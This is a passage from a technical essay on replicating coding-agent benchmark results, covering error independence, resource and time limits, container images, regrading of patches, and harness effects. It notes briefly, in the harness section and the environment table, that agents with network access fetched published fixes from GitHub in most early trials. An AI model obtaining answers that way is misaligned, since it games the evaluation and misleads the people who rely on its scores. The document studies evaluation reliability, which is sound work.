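Kitchenham's advice assumes that people who work separately make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested a similar assumption about software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority will seldom be wrong at the same time. Some engineers had proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting any answer that both gave, much as readers accept a benchmark score when two evaluations agree.

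Knight and Leveson gave students at two universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it among themselves. The program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

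Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Some of the shared failures came from the same mistake. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which will be 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the second possibility. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounded the numbers. Knight and Leveson suspected that different people make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They did not think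 the specification had caused these faults. The common faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so working at different universities did not prevent shared mistakes.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their complaints at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the students in the experiment had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In the critics' own study, six teams wrote a program in six languages, and the 82 faults they removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

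Knight and Leveson objected to counting identical faults, because two programs with different faults in unrelated parts of the code can still fail on the same input. The critics had published no failure rates for their six programs and had not tested whether the failures were independent. The critics' 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which limited how much the programs could differ.

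The best evidence against the critics is a later experiment with 20 programs from four universities, reported by a group under David Eckhardt of NASA in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Knight and Leveson say that its development method was close to the one the critics favoured, that one of the critics took part, and that its programs also did not fail independently. They were defending their own work and chose which criticisms to quote, but the NASA result doesn't depend on their experiment.

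The original experiment used students, one problem and programs of no more than about a thousand lines, and its authors did not claim that the result would hold for other software. Combining separate versions did reduce failures. In their reply, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, which is about a seventeenth as high.

Marking two components of a coding evaluation as separate is therefore a reason to expect fewer shared errors, but it doesn't rule them out. Two teams that write their own tests for the same date parser may both forget 29 February. The risk may grow as more people use language models to write software. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that cheap model-written programs have led people to experiment with many versions of a program written to one specification. A replicator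 could also use a model to write a second set of hidden tests, but if the same model wrote both sets, they might well miss the same cases.

A team can check whether two graders make errors independently by giving both the same 200 patches, which experienced programmers have already judged with care. If each grader is wrong on 20 patches and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about two. If both are wrong on 12, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. But graders of coding agents make mistakes often enough for a modest test to be useful.

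### From rerun to independent replication

The completed list shows how far a repeat evaluation goes beyond the original. In the scale below, each level from "separate administration" to "separate tasks" includes the changes made at the level before it.

| Level | What changes | What could still make both results wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Nothing on purpose, but the trials are fresh | Any component on the list |
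| Runtime-only repeat | The execution environment or the agent harness | Tasks, instructions, hidden tests, grading scripts, model endpoint |
| Separate administration | The team, evaluation harness, grading scripts and analysis code | Tasks, instructions, hidden tests |
| Separate grading | The hidden tests, or whatever else decides success | Leaked fixes, poor instructions, unrepresentative tasks |
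| Separate tasks | The tasks, instructions and container images | A method of choosing tasks that both teams follow |
| Independent replication | Every component that could make the claim wrong, except those the claim names | Mistakes that separate teams happen to make alike |

A component derived from another counts as unchanged unless the change removes the error in question. For example, V2 has much better grading scripts than the original SWE-Bench Pro but keeps most of its hidden tests, so a run on V2 does not count as separate grading.

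How independent a repeat must be depends on the claim. Separate administration can be enough to independently replicate an agent's pass rate on a named benchmark, but a claim about fixing bugs in general needs a repeat with new tasks. A runtime-only repeat is rarely enough for either claim. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three agent harnesses, but they used the same 642 tasks and hidden tests for every combination, so a fault in the tasks or tests would have affected all of them.

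Replications don't always fit one level. A team may write new tasks but reuse an old script to read the test results, and if that script misses some failures, new tasks won't correct the error. Reporting the exception is clearer than arguing about the label, because a reader who sees "separate tasks, but with the original grading scripts" knows where to look for a shared error.

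## Repeating the test on other machines or in other containers

One kind of runtime-only repeat keeps the same agent harness and changes only the execution environment. The environment can affect the score both while the agent works and while the tests run on its patch.

| Part of the environment | While the agent works | While the tests run |
|---|---|---|
| Memory limit | The system kills a build, or the whole container, before the agent finishes | The tests crash and a good patch fails |
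| Time limit | The trial ends too early | A slow test suite counts as a failure |
| Processor | Commands run slowly and use up the time limit | Tests with built-in deadlines fail |
| Network | The agent can't install a library, or it finds the published fix | Tests that download something fail |
| Container image | A missing program crashes the agent | A different version of a test tool changes the verdict |

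An evaluator can separate the two effects by running the agent in both environments, saving every patch and grading all of them in both. In this invented example, environment B has more memory than A but an outdated test tool:

| | Graded in A | Graded in B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent worked in A | 60% | 58% |
| Agent worked in B | 65% | 63% |

The extra memory adds 5 points and the outdated tool takes away 2. A team that moved the whole evaluation from A to B would have seen a rise of 3 points and missed both causes. The method is harder to use on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a command line. Its tests examine the container as the agent left it, so the evaluator would have to save the whole container.

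### Memory limits and the agent's work

*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) measured how resource limits affect an agent. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Both systems followed the benchmark's published specification, which recommends an amount of memory and processor time for each task, but they enforced it differently. Anthropic's system reserved that amount for the container and killed the container as soon as it used more, so a brief spike in memory could end a trial. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed the amount temporarily.

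Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, agent harness and tasks.

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement of the specification | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

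Raising the limit from strict enforcement to three times the specification reduced errors by 3.7 points but hardly increased success. Anthropic found that most of the trials that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but increased success by almost 4. Even if every crash avoided in this second step had become a success, more than 2 of those almost 4 points must have come from trials that had previously run to the end and failed. Avoided errors can therefore explain at most about 3.6 points of the 6-point overall rise in success, and probably fewer. The rest came from solutions that needed the extra resources, such as those that install large libraries or run tests that use a lot of memory.

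The two causes overlap in some trials. One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some agents start by installing the usual Python data science libraries, and under tight memory limits they run out before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. The crash is an infrastructure error, but it also results from the agent's choice of method. Tight limits therefore favour agents that use few resources, while generous limits favour agents that can use more.

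Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed resource allocation and a higher limit at which the container is killed, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a limit of three times the specification. This is a reasonable compromise, but a difference too small to distinguish from chance may still be real, and 2 points can change a leaderboard ranking. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the configurations are documented and matched.

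The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction for several of its own models but did not test other developers' models rigorously.

Gorinova and colleagues cite more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs by the company AI21 as evidence that container allocations, orchestration choices and random seeds change the pass rate, but they give no figure for any of the three. The claim shouldn't count as a second measurement of the effect Anthropic found unless AI21 provides a comparison in which only the allocation changed.

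### Time limits

Time limits can matter more than memory. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of all failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark, had run out of time. The share was 68% for Claude Code and 18% for Gemini CLI, though the two harnesses ran different models.

At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex CLI than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own agent harness. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, that gap closed, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex CLI's advantage had mostly been speed, so a claim that it makes these models more capable would have held only at the shorter limit. Repeating the test on a similar machine with the same limit would have confirmed the original gap without showing that it depended on the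 limit.

Time the agent spends waiting for its model to reply also counts toward the time limit. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its service responds more slowly when it is busy, but the company has not measured the effect. It suggests spreading runs over several days.

Published settings differ enough for these effects to matter in practice. For SWE-Bench Pro, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives each task 2 processors, 8 GB of memory and up to 500 steps, while the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives each task 4 processors, 16 GiB of memory, 4.5 hours and up to 250 turns. The Laguna team allocated 32 processors and 48 GB of memory to each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, and the Sage team multiplied Terminal-Bench 2.1's time limits by 12, capped at 12 hours. Both reports state their settings, but differences between their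 scores may reflect the environments as well as the models.

### Grading finished patches again

Memory and time limits can change a patch before anyone grades it. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, removed that possibility by using existing patches from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly modifies its own coding agent and tests the new versions on SWE-bench Verified.

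The researchers set their methods and decision rules in advance, then selected 1,929 evaluations, each of one agent version on one task. They ran the tests for each patch six times in fresh containers without network access, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. None of the 11,574 runs hit the time limit or ran out of memory.

The cut in processing power changed the majority verdict in only two evaluations, both on the same task from the documentation tool Sphinx. Those two were also the only evaluations whose verdicts varied across the three runs with four processors.

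This seems to conflict with *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests* (2023), which ran tests 300 times in 16 configurations. It found that available resources affected nearly half of the flaky tests, which are tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. But that figure excludes tests not found to be flaky, and Ding and colleagues covered only three Python projects, whose tests may be unusually stable.

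More verdicts differed from the archive. In 23 evaluations, or 1.2%, all six new runs contradicted the recorded verdict:

| Evaluations | Project | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Astropy | The benchmark's maintainers had dropped a required test from the list |
| 9 | Sphinx | Required tests fetch a web page, and the new runs had no network access |
| 7 | Django | Unknown |

A second member of the team repeated all the runs on another machine. The seven Django patches had passed in all 42 runs on the first machine, but they failed in all 42 on the second. The failures came with database errors that matched those in the archive, so the first machine may have been the unusual one. The patches and recorded code versions were identical, and nobody has found the cause.

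Someone with only the first machine would have seen six identical verdicts for each patch and concluded that the archive was wrong. Testing on the second machine was much more informative than a seventh run on the first would have been.

Container images can also change without notice, because maintainers rebuild them under the same name. When Ding and colleagues replaced the original images with rebuilt ones on the second machine, 16 of the 1,929 majority verdicts (0.83%) changed. Eight were for Astropy patches that had failed every run in the old images and passed every run in the new ones. The old and new images contained different versions of the test tool pytest, and runs in the old images logged errors in the test suite, but the comparison doesn't prove that pytest was responsible. The other eight changes involved tests that were sensitive to timing or already unstable.

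None of this changed which agent version came first or how the system's three variants ranked, the two decisions that the team checked. The variants were the full system and two with a feature removed. The margins were wide, however. The best agent version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so the team knew before it began that at least 13 verdicts would have to change in the right direction to displace the best version. Only seven changes could have reversed the order of the top two variants. There were 23 changes, but almost all of them affected versions of the full system, and they cancelled out for the leading version.

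So the study supports the archive's final choice of agent, but not the general claim that machines don't affect rankings. Regrading old patches also can't show how different test results would have changed the system's development. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses test results to decide which versions to develop further, so a different result early on might have led to different agents.

### When the grade is a running time

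A slow machine usually makes SWE-bench tests take longer without changing whether they pass, but running time determines the grade on benchmarks that ask agents to make software faster.

In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked three such benchmarks by rerunning their reference patches, which are the developers' own optimisations. They ran each patch three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. The machines had the same memory and number of virtual processors but used different generations of Intel and AMD chips. A patch remained valid if it still met the rule that qualified its task for the benchmark. GSO, for example, generally requires the new code to run at least 1.2 times as fast as the old.

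| Benchmark | Tasks | Patch faster than the old code in all 12 replays | Patch valid in all 12 replays | Median change in running time | Median variation between replays (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% | 3.81 points |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.41 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% | 2.41 points |

SWE-Perf's times varied least, but most of its speedups are tiny, so only 11 of its 140 patches stayed valid. It took its speed checks from projects' ordinary unit tests, which may hardly use the code that the developers optimised. The other two benchmarks use workloads designed to measure performance.

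Two details make the comparison less stark. First, staying valid in all 12 replays is a strict requirement, because a patch with an independent 90% chance of passing each replay would pass all 12 only 28% of the time. Second, SWE-Perf's median is a cautious estimate of the improvement that the data support, whereas the other two medians come from plain ratios of running times. But neither detail explains why only 48 of SWE-Perf's patches were consistently faster than the code they replaced.

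Chen and colleagues tested reference patches, so their results do not show how often changing machines would reorder the agents. The results do show that an agent's score on most SWE-Perf tasks depends on a comparison with a speedup that may disappear on another machine. Anyone repeating a speed benchmark should first rerun the reference patches on the new machine and treat separately any tasks whose speedup has disappeared.

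A crowded machine can also mislead the agent while it works. An agent optimising a program times several versions and keeps the fastest, so it may reject the better version if other containers take some of its processors during one measurement. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reserved resources with a system that promised containers more than the machine had. Some of the agents' final scores rose and others fell, so a higher score on the shared machine wasn't evidence of a better set-up. The paper presents a scheduling system meant to solve this problem, which gave the researchers a reason to emphasise it, but a small replication can easily avoid the risk by running timed tasks one at a time.

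### Preparing the second environment

A new environment can introduce its own faults, so a lower score may reflect problems with the replication more than problems with the original. The usual precaution is to grade known-correct patches before running any agent. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) applied this check to its own evaluator for SWE-bench tasks. The correct patches failed on 23 of the 50 sampled tasks, and without the check those failures would have counted against the agents.

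An environment that passes this check may still work only for the reference patch. Some evaluators cut off the network during grading and supply a store of the libraries that the reference patch needs. Ding and colleagues rebuilt such a store for 11 Go tasks, and the reference patch passed on all of them. But of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted, six failed every run, and all six passed once the researchers added the libraries those patches used. On one task, agents had chosen versions of a library that the reference patch didn't use. The researchers picked tasks where the problem was likely to arise, so the result doesn't show how common it is. (The benchmark's ordinary offline setting rejected none of the 59 accepted patches that it could have affected, but that is too few to rule out occasional rejections.) A replicator who plans to change network access should therefore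 also grade a few accepted patches that differ from the reference.

The settings in a configuration file may not be the ones in force. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents manage changing workloads, set a memory limit of 8 GiB for each container, but the system did not enforce it and measured use sometimes exceeded it. Comparing the logs with the limits can reveal this kind of mismatch.

The team has to decide before it starts how to handle interrupted trials. *SWE-Residual* (2026) sensibly counts a trial as failed if the agent uses up its budget, but restarts it from the same initial state if a network, model-service or container fault interrupts it. After a fault during grading, *SWE-Residual* regrades the saved result where possible, so the agent doesn't get a second attempt.

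The rule is harder to apply when the system kills a trial for running out of memory, because either the container or the agent may be at fault. If an agent passes 300 of 500 trials and the system kills 20 of the rest, its pass rate is 60% when the kills count as failures and 62.5% when they are left out. Reporting both figures shows how much this choice affects the result. Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of their trials from an analysis of failures because of infrastructure errors. If such errors affect some agents or tasks more than others, excluding those trials can bias a comparison.

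### What a change of environment can rule out

Repeating a test can rule out only the parts of the environment that changed as explanations for the score. If the score holds on another company's machines with the same container image, a peculiarity of the first machines probably doesn't explain it, but a library missing from the image still might. If it holds with three times the memory, a tight memory limit probably didn't determine the result, but a short time limit still could have. Regrading saved patches, as Ding and colleagues did, can't show whether the agent would have written different patches in another environment.

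When the scores differ, the cause may lie in either environment, as the Django patches show. The best way to find the cause is to change one setting at a time on the affected tasks. Environment faults can also raise a score. On one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, a broken build left the tests with no correct answer to compare against, so they accepted wrong outputs. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired it, the average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

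A repeat that changes only the environment can't reveal errors in the tasks or hidden tests. The tests for a task called polyglot-c-py, for example, had been rejecting valid solutions. After Buchanan and colleagues rewrote them in the same round of repairs, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. More memory, a faster processor or a different cloud provider would have left it near 5%.

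## Changing only the agent harness, and whether that is enough

The other kind of runtime-only repeat runs the same model in a different agent harness and keeps the tasks, grader and execution environment the same. Researchers disagree about how much this changes the result. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks, and among models of similar strength, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that changing the harness altered about as many results as rerunning the same one.

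Repeating an evaluation with only the harness changed provides limited evidence, however much the harness affects scores. If it affects them a great deal, changing it creates a new agent, whose score can't confirm the old agent's. If it hardly affects them, the two scores were likely to be similar anyway, so their agreement adds little to what an ordinary rerun would show.

### The controlled comparisons

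Most of the small differences come from comparisons of complete harnesses that people already use. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each in its developer's own harness and in deepagents, which works with models from many companies. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models (which anyone can download) in mini-swe-agent, OpenCode and Pi on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified.

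The larger differences mostly come from more demanding conditions. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness. The plain configuration gave the model the whole conversation and stopped when it no longer fitted into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The managed configuration shortened old command output as the window filled, and intervened when the model kept repeating itself. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests, each of which had to build on the code from the previous one. Zhang and colleagues also cite gaps from 2025 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard between SWE-Agent, a harness for repairing code repositories, and the leaderboard's general-purpose harness.

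In the table below, differences are in percentage points. Liu and Han's intervals are 90% intervals, and the rest are 95%.

| Comparison | Design | Size | Difference in pass rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | Two models in three harnesses, one trial per task | 50 tasks | 0 to 8 between harnesses | 0 to 18 for the largest gap |
| Arjmandi, Opus 4.8 | Developer's harness minus deepagents, two trials per task | 80 tasks | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
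| Arjmandi, GPT-5.5 | The same | 80 tasks | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |
| Dan and colleagues | Best of three harnesses minus worst, one counted trial per task | 642 tasks | GLM-5.3: 0.9; Kimi K3: 1.7; Inkling: 7.5 | −0.9 to 2.8; 0.3 to 3.2; 4.7 to 10.2 |
| Liu and Han, average of four models | Claude Code minus mini-swe-agent, one or two runs | Up to 445 tasks | +0.2 | −0.9 to +1.2 |
| Liu and Han, Qwen3.8-27B | mini-swe-agent minus OpenCode, one run each | 445 tasks | +9.2 | 6.1 to 12.3 |
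| Liu and Han, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | OpenCode minus mini-swe-agent, two runs each | 45 hard tasks | +14 | 7 to 23 |
| Lewis, small context window | Managed minus plain configuration, one trial per task | 169 tasks | +17.2 (from 43 solved to 72) | 10.7 to 23.7 |
| Lewis, large context window | The same | 169 tasks | −0.6 (from 102 solved to 101) | −5.9 to +4.7 |
| Cuadron and Gupta | Each of three harnesses minus mini-swe-agent, four models, one attempt per chain | 58 chains | From 0.0 to −29.3 | −9.3 to +10.0 for the smallest; −42.1 to −16.9 for the largest |
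| Leaderboard gaps cited by Zhang and colleagues | SWE-Agent minus general-purpose harness | 50 tasks | 34 for two models, nearly 48 for a third | None given |

Some of these figures are the largest of many, which tends to exaggerate them. For example, OpenCode had a 14-point lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but on the other 445 tasks the same model's scores in the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. The leaderboard gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, since even two separate samples of 50 tasks would give a margin of error of only about 18 points. But the leaderboard entries may also have differed in other settings.

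The reruns in Liu and Han provide a baseline for judging the smaller gaps. On the 45 hardest tasks, two runs of the same model in the same harness typically had different pass-or-fail results on 13% of tasks. Two runs in different harnesses also differed on 13%, and two runs with different models differed on 26%. Scores changed by less than these percentages because some tasks changed from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. No harness seemed to have tasks on which it reliably beat another. Of the 12 tasks on which a pair of harnesses disagreed in both runs, the same harness passed both times on five, and the harness that passed changed between runs on seven.

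A single run can easily suggest a difference that isn't there. In the first run on the 445 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, the model scored 3.4 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. A team with only the second run would have reported a harness effect, but over both runs the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

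In Dan and colleagues' pass-or-fail results, differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation, between models for 2.7% and between harnesses for 0.3%. Particular pairings of model and harness accounted for another 0.4%, and most of the remaining 65% was variation from one run to the next. Average scores still ranged from 92.2% in Pi to 95.2% in OpenCode. The harness share can be this small despite that gap because tasks and chance account for most of the total variation.

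Zhang and colleagues accept that their thesis would fail if scores varied more between models than between harnesses in a controlled grid of long tasks and comparable models. Scores did vary more between models in this grid, but mainly because Inkling was much weaker than the other two. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 averaged within 1 point of each other, no more than the gaps between harnesses on either model. The results for these two therefore don't refute the thesis, although these differences are all tiny.

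### Token costs

Harnesses can differ far more in their use of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) than in pass rate, so a repeat that confirms a score doesn't confirm token use. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but they acknowledge that differences in how the harnesses count tokens could contribute to the gap. With one model, Goose's figures work out at about 750 tokens per turn. According to Liu and Han, the instructions that a harness sends with every step take 800 tokens in mini-swe-agent and 16,600 in Claude Code, before any conversation. Goose's total may therefore leave out text that OpenCode's includes.

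Arjmandi made a similar mistake and corrected it. The first version of his paper counted some tokens twice for deepagents and put its cost per solved task at 2.6 times that of the developer's harness on Opus 4.8. The corrected estimate is 1.3 to 1.6 times, but some usage records are missing, so it is uncertain even which harness costs more. Liu and Han priced each trial from its own token counts and found that the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive harness ranged from under 10% to a factor of four, depending on the model.

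### Why the effects differ

Context pressure explains most of Lewis's result. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the plain configuration often ran out of space before finishing a patch, and it solved 43 tasks while the managed configuration solved 72. With 43,008 tokens, the plain configuration solved 76 and the managed one 87. With 262,144 tokens, almost no trial filled the window and the managed configuration's lead disappeared. The small-window gain also appeared with three other models, though for one of them the increase in solved tasks could have been chance. When Lewis compared whole repositories instead of single tasks, the gain in solved tasks on SWE-bench Verified was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, but a similar gain on SWE-Bench Pro was significant.

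A window of 20,480 tokens is small by current standards. In Liu and Han's study, the two Qwen models had windows of about 131,000 tokens. On 11 of the 45 hard tasks, one of them still ran out of space in mini-swe-agent, which doesn't shorten its history. That model also failed most of those 11 tasks in the other two harnesses, so the overflow prevented few passes.

Limits on time and steps also affect the comparison. Vats and Golev stopped Goose and OpenHands-SDK after 40 turns, but OpenCode had no setting to limit turns, and between 12% and 29% of its trials ran for 40 turns or more.

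Arjmandi stopped each trial after 20 minutes and graded whatever patch existed. Opus 4.8 reached this limit in 32 of 160 trials in deepagents and in one trial in its developer's harness. Eleven of the patches from those 32 trials passed. In design documents deposited beforehand, Arjmandi had counted a timeout as a failure. Under that rule, Opus 4.8 would have passed 69 of 160 trials in deepagents (43%) and 78 of 159 in its developer's harness (49%), so the developer's harness would have led by 6 points instead of trailing by about 1.

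GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved between 95.6% and 97.7% of SWE-Bench Pro V2 in every harness, so no harness could have added more than about 4 points. Dan and colleagues also reran trials that hit the time limit without passing, which gave slow combinations of model and harness a second chance and may have further narrowed the gaps between harnesses. Inkling had more room to improve, and on the 51 hardest tasks it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

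Some models may depend on the harness they trained with. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness scored as much as 29 points lower in another. Commercial models tested in their developers' own harnesses show much less of this dependence. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-swe-agent and 38 in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 in DeepSeek's own harness, within the range of its results in the three general harnesses.

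A harness can also suit one kind of task better than another. In Arjmandi's study, Opus 4.8 did 9.0 points worse in its developer's harness on 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. The overall difference of −1.25 points is the average of these two results weighted by the number of tasks, so equal numbers of each kind would have given about +7 points.

Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, and whether the result is significant after correction depends on which tests the correction covers, so the split needs to be tested in a new experiment. Tasks on which the two developers' agents had disagreed in a trial run made up 30% of the task pool, compared with 9% of the full collection, so even the overall averages apply only to this mixture.

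In BOBA, small differences in failure rate can add up over a chain of requests. An agent that fails 3% of requests independently gets through 20 without a failure 54% of the time. At a 5% failure rate, this drops to 36%. This calculation exaggerates the effect because BOBA's main score does not penalize failures that the agent later repairs. However, one broken request can still spoil a whole chain.

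The largest drop came when GLM-5.3-Flash moved from mini-swe-agent to Codex CLI and completed 15 chains instead of 32. In Codex CLI, it broke previously passing tests in 36 chains, compared with 15 in mini-swe-agent. Seven of Cuadron and Gupta's 12 intervals include zero, and none of the harnesses beat mini-swe-agent. But the three comparisons for each model all use the same mini-swe-agent run, so a lucky run would have made every other harness look worse.

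### When a comparison finds no difference

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two harnesses are equal. If both harnesses attempt the same *n* tasks once, and *d* is the share of tasks on which their verdicts differ, the standard error of a small difference in pass rate is approximately

√( *d* / *n* ).

When *d* is 13%, the 95% margin is about 10 points with 50 tasks and about 3 points with 445. A margin of 2 points would take about 1,250 tasks, more than twice the number in SWE-bench Verified. When pass rates are close to 100%, verdicts differ less often, so the margin is smaller. Kimi K3's results in Pi and OpenCode differed on only 23 of 642 tasks, which gives a margin of about 1.5 points.

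To support a claim of equality, a team should set a margin, the largest difference it would regard as unimportant, and check that the whole interval falls within it. The intervals reported by Vats and Golev and by Arjmandi are too wide for any useful margin, as Arjmandi says of his own results. Liu and Han could exclude a difference of more than 5 points in eight of 12 comparisons on single models. They first set the margin at 10 points and tightened it after collecting the data, so the test was stricter but the final margin wasn't fixed in advance. Their 2-point bound applies only to the comparison between Claude Code and mini-swe-agent, averaged over four models.

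### Keeping everything else the same

Changing the harness often changes other parts of the setup too. Dan and colleagues found that Pi and OpenCode gave agents a different version of Node (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser) than the grader used. In 13 trials, an agent rebuilt a component with the wrong version and the grader crashed. OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, so two of its tools fail without a network connection. Liu and Han installed the program beforehand.

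They had cut off the network because agents running DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of early trials. If one harness offers web search and another doesn't, a comparison with network access may partly measure which agent finds the answer online.

The software that connects a harness to a benchmark can matter even more. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% on one benchmark with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Before the main run, a team should read some transcripts from the new harness to check that the agent receives the full task and that the evaluation harness collects its patch. The team should also rerun the original harness alongside the new one. Otherwise, a change in the model service or the container images could look like an effect of the new harness.

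### Three views of the runtime-only repeat

A runtime-only repeat, which changes just the harness or the machine, is a good first step because runtime faults are common and can be large. The incomplete connection lowered one harness's score by 54 points, and memory limits alone changed Anthropic's Terminal-Bench scores by 6 points. Such a repeat exposes these faults with little effort, and any difference has few possible causes because the tasks and tests stay the same. The case for stopping there is weaker, because it assumes that the runtime is the most likely source of error, which isn't always true. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, 29% of tasks had faulty instructions or tests.

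Some people think repeating an evaluation with a different harness isn't enough, because the tasks, tests, grader and model are still shared. For example, the vuls task described earlier has an unstated rule about ".app" names. Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on this task in Claude Code and mini-swe-agent, and the model failed in both.

The model may have failed the first time because it couldn't do the task or because the test rejected a reasonable solution. A second failure would be expected in either case, so running the task with a second harness couldn't show which explanation was right.

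The same thing happened on the 18 tasks mentioned earlier, which no agent passed until Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions. Before the repair, any two harnesses would have produced the same score of 0% on these tasks, but afterward all the leading systems solved 15.

A third view is that repeating an evaluation in a new harness isn't replication, because it tests a new agent. Lewis concludes that an evaluation tests the model and harness together, so two teams that name the same model may be testing different things. Two such teams could disagree about Qwen3.8-27B and both be right, since it passed 353 of 445 tasks (79.3%) in mini-swe-agent and 312 (70.1%) in OpenCode.

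The tests were the same, but 34 of the OpenCode trials ended when a response reached its maximum length, and 33 of those failed. Claude Code asks the model to continue after such a cut-off, but OpenCode doesn't. None of mini-swe-agent's trials ended this way. People who used this version of OpenCode with the same settings would have had the same cut-offs, so the lower score is a correct measurement of that agent.

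The length limit probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When Liu and Han raised it and ran 73 affected tasks twice, passes increased from 86 to 99 of 146 runs. That is six or seven more passes each time through the tasks, or about 1.5 points of the 9-point gap, and even this increase could be chance. Both scores can be right even if the full cause is unknown. If the original report had credited the 79% to "Qwen3.8-27B" without naming a harness, the OpenCode result would have looked like a failed replication.

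Small harness updates may not matter much. On a set of 45 hard tasks, the number Claude Opus 5 solved differed by at most one between a year-old release of Claude Code and the current one. If every update counted as creating a new agent, almost no score could be replicated for long, because popular harnesses release new versions more than twice a day. A sensible rule is to treat the harness as part of the agent if the claim names it, and to accept a different version only after checking that the change doesn't affect the result.

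### Which claims it can settle

The answer also depends on which runtime changed, because a new agent harness changes the agent, while a new execution environment normally doesn't.

| Claim | Same agent, new execution environment | Same model, new agent harness |
|---|---|---|
| This coding agent has this pass rate on this benchmark | Enough if the only doubts concern chance and the machines | Not a replication |
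| One model ranks above another whatever the agent harness | Not enough | Enough for this benchmark if all the models run in several new harnesses and the tests don't favour one of them |
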